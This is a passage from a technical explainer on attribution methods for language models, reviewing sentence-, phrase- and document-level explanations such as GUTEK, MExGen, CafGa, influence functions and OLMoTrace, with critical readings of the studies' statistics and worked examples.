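Rychener and colleagues built GUTEK, a sentence-level version of LIME. It removes as few sentences as possible at a time, then fits a linear formula to the model's outputs, weighting all versions of the text equally. They tested it on QUACKIE, a benchmark in which a model decides whether a passage can answer a question. The correct explanation is the sentence that contains the answer. The main score measures how well the sentences a method chooses overlap with the correct one, and a perfect score is 100. The benchmark uses two models, a classifier and a question-answering (QA) model. "Runs"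 in the table are versions of the text given to the model.

| Method | Runs | Score, classifier | Score, QA model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | – | 24.6 | 25.4 |
| LIME, word scores added up | 10 | 37.7 | 38.5 |
| LIME, word scores added up | 100 | 58.0 | 69.9 |
| SHAP, word scores added up | 100 | 54.9 | 65.9 |
| Integrated Gradients, word scores added up | – | 66.7 | 85.9 |
| Gradient saliency, word scores added up | – | 74.7 | 91.1 |
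| GUTEK | 10 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| GUTEK | 100 | 91.4 | 90.5 |

GUTEK also did better on a measure of how highly each method ranked the correct sentence. On the classifier, it scored 90.8 with ten runs, while LIME scored 66.5 with a hundred. A third measure compares the correct sentence's score with the spread of the other sentences' scores. LIME did slightly better on this measure for the QA model, scoring 40.9 to GUTEK's 37.4, but a random choice scored 37.3, so the measure isn't very informative.

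These results come from QUACKIE, a benchmark that suits GUTEK because the correct explanation is a whole sentence, so a method gets no extra credit for picking out the exact words of the answer. QUACKIE also assumes that the model relied on the sentence containing the answer, which is likely for a good model but not certain. Giving every method the same number of runs puts word-level methods at a disadvantage, because ten runs are enough to score five sentences but far too few to score 138 words. But when Rychener and colleagues gave LIME 1,000 runs on a sample of the passages, GUTEK still did better.

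The table shows that adding up word scores can work well. Gradient saliency, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's embedding, matched GUTEK on the QA model, even though its scores don't add up to the output. On passages from Reddit it scored 85.3 for that model, while GUTEK scored 76.9 with ten runs and 87.0 with a hundred. Gradient saliency never deletes any text, so its result fits the idea that damaged text and too few runs lower the scores of LIME and SHAP. But it needs access to the model's internals, and it scored well below GUTEK on the classifier.

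### Whether sentence scores are more stable

Zafar and colleagues tested stability on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, using BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each. They trained each model twice from different random starting weights. On the film reviews and Wikipedia articles, the two copies gave the same prediction at least 96% of the time, so Zafar and colleagues reasoned that the copies' explanations should match too. They also made a third copy and randomised all its weights outside the text encoder, so its explanations should differ.

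For each text, they took the top-scoring quarter of the words or sentences from two copies. The overlap is the number of units in both lists divided by the number in either. The table shows the range across the four models, with scores from SHAP and from directly removing sentences.

| Texts | Sentence overlap minus word overlap, two trained copies | Sentence overlap minus word overlap, trained and untrained copies |
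| --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | +5 to +22 points | −17 to +14 points |
| Medical abstracts | +9 to +17 | −17 to +2 |
| Wikipedia articles | −25 to −4 | −44 to −6 |

Positive numbers in the middle column and negative numbers in the right column favour sentences. Sentences did better in 8 of 12 cases on the test with two trained copies and in 10 of 12 on the other. The four exceptions in the middle column are all from Wikipedia, where the two trained copies agreed more about words than about sentences for every model.

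Some of the advantage for sentences comes from having fewer units to rank. In a text of four sentences, the top quarter is one sentence, and two unrelated rankings will pick the same one a quarter of the time. In a text of a hundred words, the top quarter is 25 words, and the chance that both rankings pick the same 25 is about 1 in 10²³. The average overlap by chance is 25% for the sentences and about 14% for the words.

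The overlap for one sentence out of four can also only be 0% or 100%. If two copies agree on the top sentence in just over half the texts, the median overlap is 100%. This coarseness helps sentences in a different way on the untrained test. Two unrelated rankings of four sentences have different top sentences three times out of four, which puts the typical difference between sentences and words at around −12 points. Five of the eight results for film reviews and medical abstracts lie between −11 and −17. Those texts average eight to ten sentences, so chance affects them less than in this example, but it could still explain part of the result. Chance matters much less for the Wikipedia articles, which average 117 sentences, and there the two tests give opposite results.

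High overlap isn't necessarily a good sign, because sentence scores can hide a difference between two copies of a model. If one copy relies on "dull" and the other on "tedious" in the same sentence, their sentence scores would agree, and only the word scores would correctly show the difference.

When Zafar and colleagues used Integrated Gradients and added up the scores in each sentence, sentences usually matched better between the two trained copies. But in 10 of 12 cases they also matched better between the trained and untrained copies, which counts against scoring by sentence. Length may be a reason, although the paper doesn't test it, because adding scores tends to put long sentences near the top whatever the model has learned.

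Another test ran SHAP ten times on the same text and model. Directly scored sentences overlapped between runs by 12 to 67 points more than words did. This is probably because SHAP could run the model only about 2,000 times, which is enough to cover the 1,024 subsets of ten sentences but not the roughly 10⁷⁰ subsets of the words in an average film review. When Zafar and colleagues instead added up word scores to get sentence scores, sentences were more stable than words in only 3 of 12 cases. Anyone who wants stable sentence scores therefore has to compute them by removing sentences rather than by adding up word scores.

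### Do highlighted sentences help people?

Zafar and colleagues also ran an experiment with paid online workers. One group judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and another judged whether Wikipedia articles had a promotional or neutral tone. Participants saw text with highlighted words, highlighted sentences or no highlights. The highlights covered at most 10% of the text. If a sentence was longer than that, the highlighting stopped partway through, so some people in the sentence condition saw highlighted fragments.

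| Condition | Accuracy, film reviews | Accuracy, Wikipedia | Average time for 50 Wikipedia articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No highlights | 0.87 | 0.62 | 38 minutes |
| Words | 0.80 | 0.61 | 52 minutes |
| Sentences | 0.84 | 0.65 | 34 minutes |

People did better with highlighted sentences than with highlighted words on both tasks, but on film reviews they did best with no highlights. Zafar and colleagues suggest that highlights help only when the task is hard.

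Their tests don't support their conclusion that sentence explanations are "significantly more effective than their token-based counterparts". Comparing three conditions in pairs gives three chances of a false positive, so they lowered the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.017. The difference between words and sentences was not significant at that threshold for either film reviews (p = 0.03) or Wikipedia (p = 0.10). The overall test across the three conditions found a significant difference for film reviews (p = 0.001) but not for Wikipedia (p = 0.19), and the best condition for film reviews was the one without highlights.

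The evidence is probably weaker than these p-values suggest, because the tests treat the 2,150 judgements of film reviews and 1,950 judgements of Wikipedia articles as independent. Each participant judged 50 texts, which implies only 43 people for the reviews and 39 for the articles, so one careless person could account for 50 judgements. The paper reports no significance test for the times, which look more impressive but varied a lot between participants (the standard deviation was 27 minutes with words and 19 with sentences).

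Participants also didn't see the model's prediction, and their task was to find the right label. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether sentence highlights help people notice when a model is wrong. It does give reason to run a larger study, and some reason to worry that highlighted words can distract people from a text they could have understood without help.

### Sentences in a model's reasoning

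Many generative models now write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) argue that sentences are a good unit for studying this text, because they are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several steps. They studied 20 solutions that a 14-billion-parameter model wrote to maths problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

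Deleting a sentence from a chain of reasoning leaves the later sentences in place, including any that depend on it. Bogdan and colleagues instead had the model write the rest of the solution again, 100 times with the sentence and 100 times from the point just before it. From the second set, they kept only the solutions in which the model replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning. The sentence's importance is how much the final answers differ:

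importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

Here Sᵢ is the original sentence, Tᵢ is its replacement, and A and A′ are the final answers with and without the original. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. Sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step scored highest, and calculations scored lower.

A technique that takes less compute is to interrupt the model after each sentence, prompt it for an answer and see how the answer changes. On the same solutions, this technique scored calculations highest. Bogdan and colleagues object that a calculation may just carry out a plan set by an earlier sentence, in which case the change in the answer should be attributed to that planning sentence.

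Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and averaged the effect over the tokens of each later sentence. The results correlated at only 0.20 with those from rewriting, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. With correlations this low, the two methods will often disagree about which sentence mattered most. Bogdan and colleagues still consider the correlations substantial, since the measures capture partly different things and rewriting is noisy.

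Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, do delete sentences, because they want to explain one particular chain of reasoning with little computation. Their method removes each sentence or other unit once, leaves the rest unchanged, and measures how much less probable each later unit becomes. The length of the sentence being explained also causes a problem here. If a deletion lowers the log probability of every later token by 0.1, a 10-token sentence loses 1.0 and a 40-token sentence loses 4.0. They therefore take the average per token, which is 0.1 for both. On a set of school maths problems, their scores were up to 15–30% more faithful than attention blocking, depending on the model.

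Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, avoid deleting text because the result would depend on how the model interprets the altered version. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and ask the model for an answer. With gpt-oss-20b, one sentence usually caused most of the change in confidence, and the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. On average, this sentence was closer to the middle of the reasoning than to the end, and the sentences after it barely changed the answer. These figures exclude problems that the model could solve without reasoning.

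The finding that a single sentence is decisive is partly a product of the method. In the three-word example, cutting the text after the first sentence gives an output of 0, and adding the second raises it to 1. The method therefore gives the second sentence all the credit, although both are necessary. Scalena and colleagues' results are better evidence that the later sentences are unnecessary than that one earlier sentence alone determined the output.

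Even unnecessary sentences can affect the answer if they are wrong. Scalena and colleagues changed numbers in solutions to hard maths problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the decisive sentence, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs, but when they changed 50%, it stayed the same in only 72%. When they instead changed numbers up to and including the decisive sentence, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs with 20% changed and 27% with 50% changed.

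### What a sentence score hides

A sentence score doesn't show which word mattered. Rychener and colleagues compare explanations of a negative film review. LIME highlights "worst", while GUTEK highlights the whole sentence, so the reader can see that the reviewer meant the worst *villain* and not the worst screenplay. They count this as an advantage. But the classifier in this example works from word frequencies, and such classifiers normally ignore word order, so it probably didn't use any information about what "worst" referred to. The sentence helps the reader understand the review, but may make them too confident that the classifier's output reflected the same meaning.

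Sentence scores also work poorly when the evidence is spread throughout a text. Zafar and colleagues removed the highest-scoring units from film reviews until BERT's prediction changed. On average, they had to remove 15% of the text when the units were words and 61% when they were sentences. In their example, the important words are scattered throughout the review, so removing them a sentence at a time means removing nearly everything. Part of the gap is unavoidable, since removing a sentence always removes unimportant words too. Deleting scattered words may also flip the prediction by garbling the text. Direct scores did better than sums on this test in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 4 to 17 points, but the test removes whole sentences, which resembles how the direct scores were made.

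The same difficulty arises when a model generates answers to maths problems, because it may need a number from each of several sentences. Walker and Ewetz added irrelevant sentences to such problems and measured what percentage of the necessary sentences received a roughly equal share of the credit. With perturbation on the smallest model, the figure was 24% when they counted only direct influence and 42% with CAGE. The highest figure for any method and model was 64%. A reader who looks only at the highest-scoring sentence would miss most of what the answer required.

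Rychener and colleagues suggest that words may suit tweets, and paragraphs may suit very long texts whose sentences depend heavily on each other, instead of sentences. Parts of sentences are another option, but a program would first have to decide where each part begins and ends.

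## Phrases, clauses and moving from coarse to fine

Word-level explanations give "not" and "bad" separate scores, and sentence-level explanations give one score to the whole sentence that contains them. A phrase-level explanation can score "not bad" as a unit. But phrases are harder for a program to find than words or sentences, because nothing in the text reliably marks where they begin and end. A long document also contains hundreds of phrases, so scoring them all takes a lot of computation.

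### Where to cut a sentence

One way to divide a sentence into phrases is to follow its grammar. *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses groups of words built around a noun or a verb, such as "the movie", "doesn't serve up" and "lots of laughs". It explains recurrent networks, an older kind of language model that processes text one word at a time. One of these networks gave a 99.46% probability that the following review was negative: "The story may be new, but the movie doesn't serve up lots of laughs." At the word level, "does" counted against the negative label, but at the phrase level, "doesn't serve up" counted strongly in favour of it. At the clause level, the first half of the sentence counted weakly against the label and the second half strongly in favour.

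In their formula, a phrase's score is the sum of its words' scores. The phrase display is therefore easier to read than the word display, but it adds no information about how the words interact.

A parse tree, a diagram of which words in a sentence depend on which others, makes fuller use of grammar. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) starts from the word at the top of the tree, usually the main verb. Each branch below it becomes a phrase if it has ten words or fewer. The program divides longer branches in the same way, then rejoins some fragments, such as "to" and "the store". The units can still be very uneven. In one of the paper's examples, "Born", "and" and "raised" are three units, while "she rose to fame in the late 1990s" is one.

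Hierarchical methods try to find out from a model's behaviour which words it treats as a unit, since these may differ from the phrases of English grammar. HEDGE (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) works from the top down, starting with the whole text and repeatedly dividing it where the parts on either side interact least. If "not" and "bad" interact strongly, HEDGE separates them late, so the reader sees "not bad" as one unit for most of the process. HEDGE scores a unit by how far the chosen category outscores the alternatives, so it works only for classifiers.

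Other methods work from the bottom up, merging single words into larger groups. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes one by Ju and colleagues that can group words that aren't next to each other, which would help with a sentence like "I was not, in the end, happy". But merging two units at a time takes 999 merges to get from 1,000 words to the whole text, whereas a top-down method can stop after a few cuts. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore consider top-down splitting more practical for long texts. Boyle and colleagues are less optimistic, and say that HEDGE and Ju and colleagues' method both struggle with long inputs.

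PartitionSHAP is the default method for text in the SHAP software library. It divides the text into clusters of tokens and gives every token in a cluster the same score, so the words in an evenly coloured stretch don't necessarily matter equally. It also produces a separate set of scores for each token of the output, so an 80-token summary has 80 sets. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues report in the first version of *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) that they found no paper describing the method.

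### People highlight more than they mean

A natural way to settle the question would be to ask people which stretches of text matter to them. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) had 48 people judge whether one sentence follows from another, using 122 pairs of sentences. Each pair got at least ten responses. The participants wrote down their reasons and highlighted the words most important to them.

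In their written reasons, people mentioned on average only 57% of the words they had highlighted. Many highlighted a whole clause and then discussed just a few words in it. Part of the gap may come from the software, which let people highlight by dragging the mouse across the text. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which annotators agreed more when they had to click each word separately. Some people may also have paraphrased a highlighted word, which wouldn't count as mentioning it.

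These are people's explanations of their own judgements, but they matter for testing explanations of models. In Sun and colleagues' tests, even randomly chosen spans scored well against human highlights, which may be partly because some annotators highlight whole clauses for convenience.

Precise highlights had a different problem, which was that they couldn't show how people thought the highlighted words were related. One pair of sentences described the same remark as a "metaphor" and a "simile". Three people highlighted exactly those two words but gave different answers, because one thought every metaphor is a simile, another thought the two are different things, and the third thought the speaker could have used both.

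### How MExGen works

MExGen, a method by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, explains answers and summaries that a generative model has based on a supplied text. It scores large units of the text first and then divides only the most important ones, so it doesn't have to use one level for the whole text.

1. **Divide the text.** A program finds the paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. The user can exclude parts that don't need a score, such as punctuation or standard instructions.
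2. **Turn the output into a number.** LIME and SHAP need a number to explain, but a generative model produces text. If the model's probabilities are available, MExGen uses the average log probability of the tokens in the original output, y:

   S(x) = (1/ℓ) × Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the altered input and ℓ is the number of tokens in the output. If only text is available, MExGen has the model write a new output from the altered input and measures how similar it is to the original output.
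3. **Score the sentences.** The simplest way is to remove one sentence at a time. Its score is S for the full text minus S for the text without it.
4. **Choose which sentences to split.** MExGen takes the k highest-scoring sentences, and can also require a minimum score.
5. **Score again.** The chosen sentences are now split into phrases or words, and the others stay whole. MExGen calculates new scores for this mixed set of units.

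The paper illustrates the second step with the question of where Beyoncé was born. The original answer is that she was born and raised in Houston. The similarity is 1.0 if the altered text leads to the same answer, and 0.01 if the new answer is that the text doesn't contain the information. The answer that she was born in Houston scores only 0.4, even though it fully answers the question. A similarity score can therefore mark a phrase as important because altering the phrase changed the wording of the answer.

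The choice of score makes a considerable difference. For one summarising model, rankings based on log probability correlated at only 0.58 with those based on BERTScore, a common measure of text similarity. Two of the similarity measures correlated at 0.91.

Removing one unit at a time can miss information that appears twice. If two sentences both give the birthplace, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero. MExGen's version of LIME, called C-LIME, therefore also removes two or three units together. It removes no more than three at a time so that the altered texts stay close to the original. A version of SHAP, called L-SHAP, removes combinations of neighbouring units, so it could still miss two matching sentences at opposite ends of a document.

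The finished explanation can be specific. In one example, a model summarised a news article about the discovery of human remains. MExGen highlighted the phrase "further skeletal remains", which the model had copied almost exactly into its summary, and "M54", the name of a road that the model had described as a "motorway".

### What the two rounds cost

Suppose a document has 40 sentences of 25 words each, and each unit takes one run of the model to remove.

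| Approach | Units to remove | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every word once | 1,000 words | 1,000 |
| Coarse to fine, first round | 40 sentences | 40 |
| Coarse to fine, second round | 37 sentences and the 75 words of the other three | 112 |
| Coarse to fine, total | | **152** |

The two rounds take about 15% of the runs. The proportion is the same (1,520 runs instead of 10,000) if each unit needs ten runs, as it did when Monteiro Paes and colleagues used C-LIME on their smaller models.

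With their larger models, they used the runs they saved to get better scores. They removed each sentence once, then gave the second round of C-LIME as many runs as there were phrases or words in the whole text. When the second round scores words, the document above would take 40 + 1,000 = 1,040 runs, slightly more than removing every word once, but each of the 112 units would get about nine runs instead of one.

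### What the first round can miss

MExGen never breaks down a sentence that scores poorly in the first round. Boyle and colleagues point out that it can therefore miss important parts of a text.

Imagine that the 40-sentence document is a loan application, and that a model approves it with a probability of 0.80. One sentence says, "The applicant has never missed a payment." (The numbers are invented.)

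| What is removed | Probability of approval | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole sentence | 0.76 | +0.04 |
| Only "never" | 0.30 | +0.50 |

When the whole sentence containing "never" is removed, the model treats the payment history as ordinary and still approves the loan, but removing only "never" makes the sentence mean that the applicant has missed a payment. If three other sentences score above +0.04, MExGen splits those instead, so "never" doesn't get its own score, even though it may matter more than any other word.

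How much this loss matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Deleting "never" reverses the sentence's meaning, so the +0.50 partly measures the effect of a claim that the applicant didn't make. The +0.04 may be more useful to someone who wants to know which facts supported the approval, but a developer checking whether the model handles negation correctly needs the word score.

The selection rule also favours text that supports the output. It ranks sentences from the most positive score to the most negative, so it tends to leave strong evidence against the output unsplit. In the film review from the start of this reference, "The first hour drags" had the lowest score, −0.13, and would be split last. Someone who wants to know what counted most against the output would have to select that sentence by hand, which MExGen allows. Splitting one more 25-word sentence in the loan application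 adds only 24 runs, so checking a few that look important takes little extra computation.

### How MExGen did in tests

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on two sets of news articles to summarise (XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail) and one set of questions about short passages (SQuAD). They removed units in order of score per token, highest first, until a fifth of the text was gone. The table shows how much the output changed as they removed units. Higher numbers are better, but they are comparable only within a row.

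| Texts | Model | PartitionSHAP | MExGen, one unit at a time | MExGen, L-SHAP | MExGen, C-LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XSUM | DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 17.2 |
| XSUM | Llama-3-8B | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.3 | 26.4 |
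| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| SQuAD | Llama-3-8B | 38.5 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 56.4 |

All three versions of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight rows, although PartitionSHAP had at least as many runs. Removing one unit at a time did almost as well as the more elaborate versions, which is useful when runs are limited.

The table is weaker evidence for mixing levels. PartitionSHAP uses different units from MExGen, but it also removes larger parts of the text at once, and either difference could explain the gap. Monteiro Paes and colleagues separated the two in one case by giving ordinary LIME the same units and number of runs as C-LIME. C-LIME still did clearly better, so some of its advantage comes from removing only a few units at a time.

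They also asked two models to explain their own summaries by ranking the numbered units of the article. DeepSeek-V3's ranking scored 10.5 on XSUM, against 12.7 for C-LIME, and 13.5 on CNN/Daily Mail, against 14.1. The smaller Granite-3.3-8B trailed C-LIME by more, 3.0 points on both datasets under the same measure. More capable models may be better at ranking their own sources, and DeepSeek-V3 is well behind today's leading models, so the gap could be smaller now.

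Next, 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company compared highlighted articles in pairs. They thought C-LIME explained the summaries better than L-SHAP (p = 0.011), although the two had scored almost the same in the automated tests. They had no significant preference between C-LIME and PartitionSHAP (p = 0.57), although C-LIME had scored much higher on the same model and dataset. The human and automated results therefore don't match on the comparison with PartitionSHAP, though the paper describes them as consistent.

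The practitioners also chose between sentence highlights and mixed highlights, in which the top sentences were divided into phrases. They preferred the mixed version by 56.2% to 43.8%, but the difference was not significant. They were judging how convincing the highlights looked, so even a clear preference wouldn't have shown that mixed highlights help people understand the model.

### Letting people choose the units

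CafGa, a tool by Boyle and colleagues, lets the user choose how to divide a text into units. The user starts with words, sentences or paragraphs, then makes any selected stretch of text a separate unit. CafGa removes the units in different combinations to estimate their Shapley values. For each altered text, it asks the model for ten answers and counts how many match the answer being explained.

Boyle and colleagues demonstrate it by asking GPT-4o-mini whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer who loves steak but won't eat raw meat. The restaurant is popular with meat lovers, but its only dish is steak tartare, which is raw. The model's answer is no, which is correct.

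The user first scored whole sentences. The top two contained the necessary facts but also other details, such as the chef's first trip to France. The user then treated phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish" as separate units. These got high scores, and the explanation's fidelity rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

Fidelity here measures how quickly the answer changes as CafGa removes or restores words, starting with the highest-scoring units. Cutting irrelevant words out of an important unit tends to raise fidelity, because the tool can then change the answer by removing fewer words. The increase shows that the user located the evidence more exactly. It doesn't support the user's conclusion that the model combined the facts correctly, because separate scores for two phrases can't show that the model connected them. Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that the measure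 is somewhat circular, since it removes text to test scores that also came from removing text.

They then ran a study in two stages. Ten people, six with machine-learning experience and four novices, used CafGa to explain a model's answers on five kinds of task. They rated the tool from 1 to 7:

| Statement | Novices | People with machine-learning experience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to use | 3.0 | 5.0 |
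| Easy to learn | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Helpful in understanding the model | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Would use it frequently | 3.3 | 4.0 |

In the second stage, four experts compared ten sets of three explanations, each with one by a participant, one by MExGen and one by PartitionSHAP. They chose the participant's explanation as the most helpful 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. The participants' explanations did best on questions that require combining several facts, where they were chosen in 75% of the comparisons.

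This study is too small to show how large any of these differences are. If one novice had rated the tool's ease of use four points higher, the novices' average would have risen from 3.0 to 4.0. The second stage produced about 40 choices, but they came from only four people, each of whom may have had consistent tastes. If people in general were evenly split between preferring human-made and automatic units, four judges would all favour the human-made ones by chance one time in 16.

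The study shows that some people can make useful units after watching a short video, and that novices may find it difficult, which are good reasons to run a larger one. It can't show whether novices would benefit from units an expert had made, because all four judges were experts. It also didn't test whether anyone became better at noticing the model's mistakes.

### The size of the output matters too

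So far the units have all been parts of the input, but the scores also depend on which part of the output they explain. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The most important word in the prompt for explaining "noir" is "black". An explanation of the whole French sentence also has to account for "chien", which depends mainly on "dog".

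With some methods, including Integrated Gradients, a word's score for the whole output is the sum of its scores for the separate output tokens, as long as the scores explain log probabilities. Here are some invented numbers, leaving out "Le" and "est":

| Output being explained | Score of "dog" | Score of "black" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "chien" | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| "noir" | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Both words | 2.1 | 1.7 |

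"Black" comes first in the explanation of "noir" but second in the explanation of both words together, although the model and the method are the same.

This matters most when a long output contains one mistake. Suppose an 80-token summary contains a wrong date that is a single token. Removing sentence A from the source lowers the log probability of the date by 4 and affects no other token. Removing sentence B lowers the log probability of every token by 0.1. MExGen averages over the whole summary, so A scores 4/80 = 0.05 and B scores 0.1. Someone looking for the source of the wrong date would then choose B instead of A. If they explained only the date, A would score 4 and B would score 0.1.

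Explaining a single word also raises the question of whether to score the words the model has already written. "Le chien est" helps the model predict "noir", so those words may get most of the credit. Nguyen warns against concluding from this that the prompt didn't matter, a mistake he calls the self-attribution fallacy.

He measured the effect with Integrated Gradients on 120 short questions. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the total attribution, and the question received 25%. When he allowed only the prompt to receive scores, about half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens changed. This experiment varied which text could receive a score, and he didn't measure how much the scores change between explaining a single word and explaining a whole answer. The answers were at most 16 tokens long, so the percentages may be quite different for a long summary.

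## Whole documents as reasons: similar cases and training texts

Word, phrase and sentence scores point to parts of the input. An explanation can also point to another document, usually from the training data. It can show the labelled texts most similar to the input, or estimate which training documents changed the output. The two approaches may pick different documents. If a model labels reviews, for example, a training review can closely resemble the input and still have had almost no effect on the label the model gives that input, perhaps because the model learned the same thing from a thousand other reviews.

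### Two reviews that are alike in the wrong way

To find similar cases, a program usually compares embeddings, in this case one list of numbers for each whole text. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measure the similarity of two texts with embeddings z₁ and z₂ like this:

similarity = e^(−‖z₁ − z₂‖²)

The part between the bars is the distance between the embeddings. The similarity is 1 if the embeddings are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance increases.

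Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for how much a review concerns horror films and one for how favourable it is. A classifier labels this review positive: "The ghost scenes terrified me. I'd watch it again." Its embedding is (1.0, +0.2). (All the numbers are invented.)

| Training review | Label | Horror | Sentiment | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The haunted house kept me awake all night. Superb. | Positive | 1.0 | +0.3 | 0.99 |
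| The haunted house sent me to sleep. Dreadful. | Negative | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.78 |
| The wedding made me laugh. I'd watch it again. | Positive | 0.0 | +0.2 | 0.37 |

The wedding review is exactly as favourable as the input but ranks last because it is about a different kind of film. The review that calls its film dreadful ranks second. Genre therefore affects the ranking more than sentiment does, but a reader who sees only the top review can't tell, because that review matches the input in both.

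The classifier may not use genre. If it labels a review positive whenever the sentiment is above zero, the horror number affects which case the reader sees without affecting the label. Hase and Bansal avoid this problem with a prototype model, which compares the input with 40 stored cases for each label and chooses the label of the closest one. Similarity then determines the output, but the reader still has to guess what the two texts have in common.

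It can be hard to tell what links a similar case to the text being explained. In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, the model gave a positive label to a sentence about a "bittersweet film" that was "rich with human events". The closest stored case praised a first-time director for editing around the sappier parts of a screenplay. The link could be sentimentality, competent film-making or praise in general, and Hase and Bansal couldn't tell which.

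### Estimating what a training document changed

The direct way to measure a document's effect is to train the model again without it and compare the outputs, which is far too expensive for a large model. Influence functions estimate the effect from the finished model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to models with up to 52 billion weights, using this formula for a training document z:

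influence(z) ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- θ is the list of the model's weights, and f(θ) is the log probability of the answer given the prompt. The gradient ∇f(θ) is the direction in which changing the weights raises that probability fastest.
- L(z, θ) is the loss on the document, which measures how badly the model predicts its tokens. ∇L(z, θ) is the direction that makes the loss worse. Training moves the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign.
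- G is the curvature, which measures how much a change in the weights would disturb the model's predictions on its training data. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the changes that would disturb them most.
- λ is a small positive number called the damping term, and I is the identity matrix. Adding λI ensures that the inverse exists and stops barely constrained weights from producing enormous scores.

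A positive result means that giving the document more weight in training would make the answer more likely.

A model with two weights shows why the curvature matters. Suppose raising either weight by 1 raises f by 2, and the curvature plus damping is 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second.

| Document | Direction in which it pushes the weights | Score without curvature | Score with curvature |
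| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 1 / 10 = 0.2 |
| B | (0, 0.5) | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 2 × 0.5 / 1 = 1 |

Document A pushes harder on its weight, but the rest of the training data holds that weight firmly, so Document B has more effect. When Grosse and colleagues left the curvature out of their calculations for a real language model, their estimates became less accurate and the top-ranked documents had no noticeable connection to the answer.

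### The cost on a large model

G has a row and a column for every weight, so for 52 billion weights it would contain about 2.7 × 10²¹ numbers. Grosse and colleagues replaced it with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the model's layers as independent and describes each with much smaller matrices. They also left out the attention layers and scored only the multilayer perceptron layers, which contain most of the weights. Fitting the approximation takes a lot of computation, but it has to be done only once per model.

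The formula also requires a gradient for every training document. Computing them all would cost about as much as training the model, and without a way to share the work, every new answer would require doing it again. Grosse and colleagues used two shortcuts:

- They kept only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the prompt and answer. This is cheap, but it can miss a passage that expresses the same idea in different words.
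- They scanned at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each and scored them for many answers at once. This avoids the bias towards shared words, but covers only a fraction of the training data.

The accuracy of the estimates is uncertain. The original theory assumes that training reaches a single best set of weights, but large models don't reach one. Earlier researchers found that influence functions poorly matched the results of retraining. Grosse and colleagues therefore checked their estimates against a substitute for retraining, which adjusts the finished model slightly to fit the document while keeping its weights and its other predictions nearly the same. EK-FAC did about as well on this test as a much slower method, but Grosse and colleagues didn't test how well the substitute reflects real training.

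Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the method performed poorly in most of their settings. They blame uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had finished and errors in approximating the curvature. More fundamentally, they object that a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

Even accurate scores rarely identify one document as the reason. Grosse and colleagues report influence on a scale where 1 means that an extra copy of a passage would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. Across the eight answers they plotted, no passage scored above 1, and few scored above 0.1. For the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the answer. Showing only the top three documents would leave out most of what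 contributed.

### OLMoTrace looks for shared wording

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) needs much less computation. It finds stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the published training data of the OLMo family of models. For the largest of these models, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

1. **Find the matches.** The program looks for the longest stretches of the answer that occur in the training data. A match can't run past the end of a sentence or start or end partway through a word.
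2. **Keep the distinctive ones.** It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words. A 450-token answer keeps up to 23 matches.
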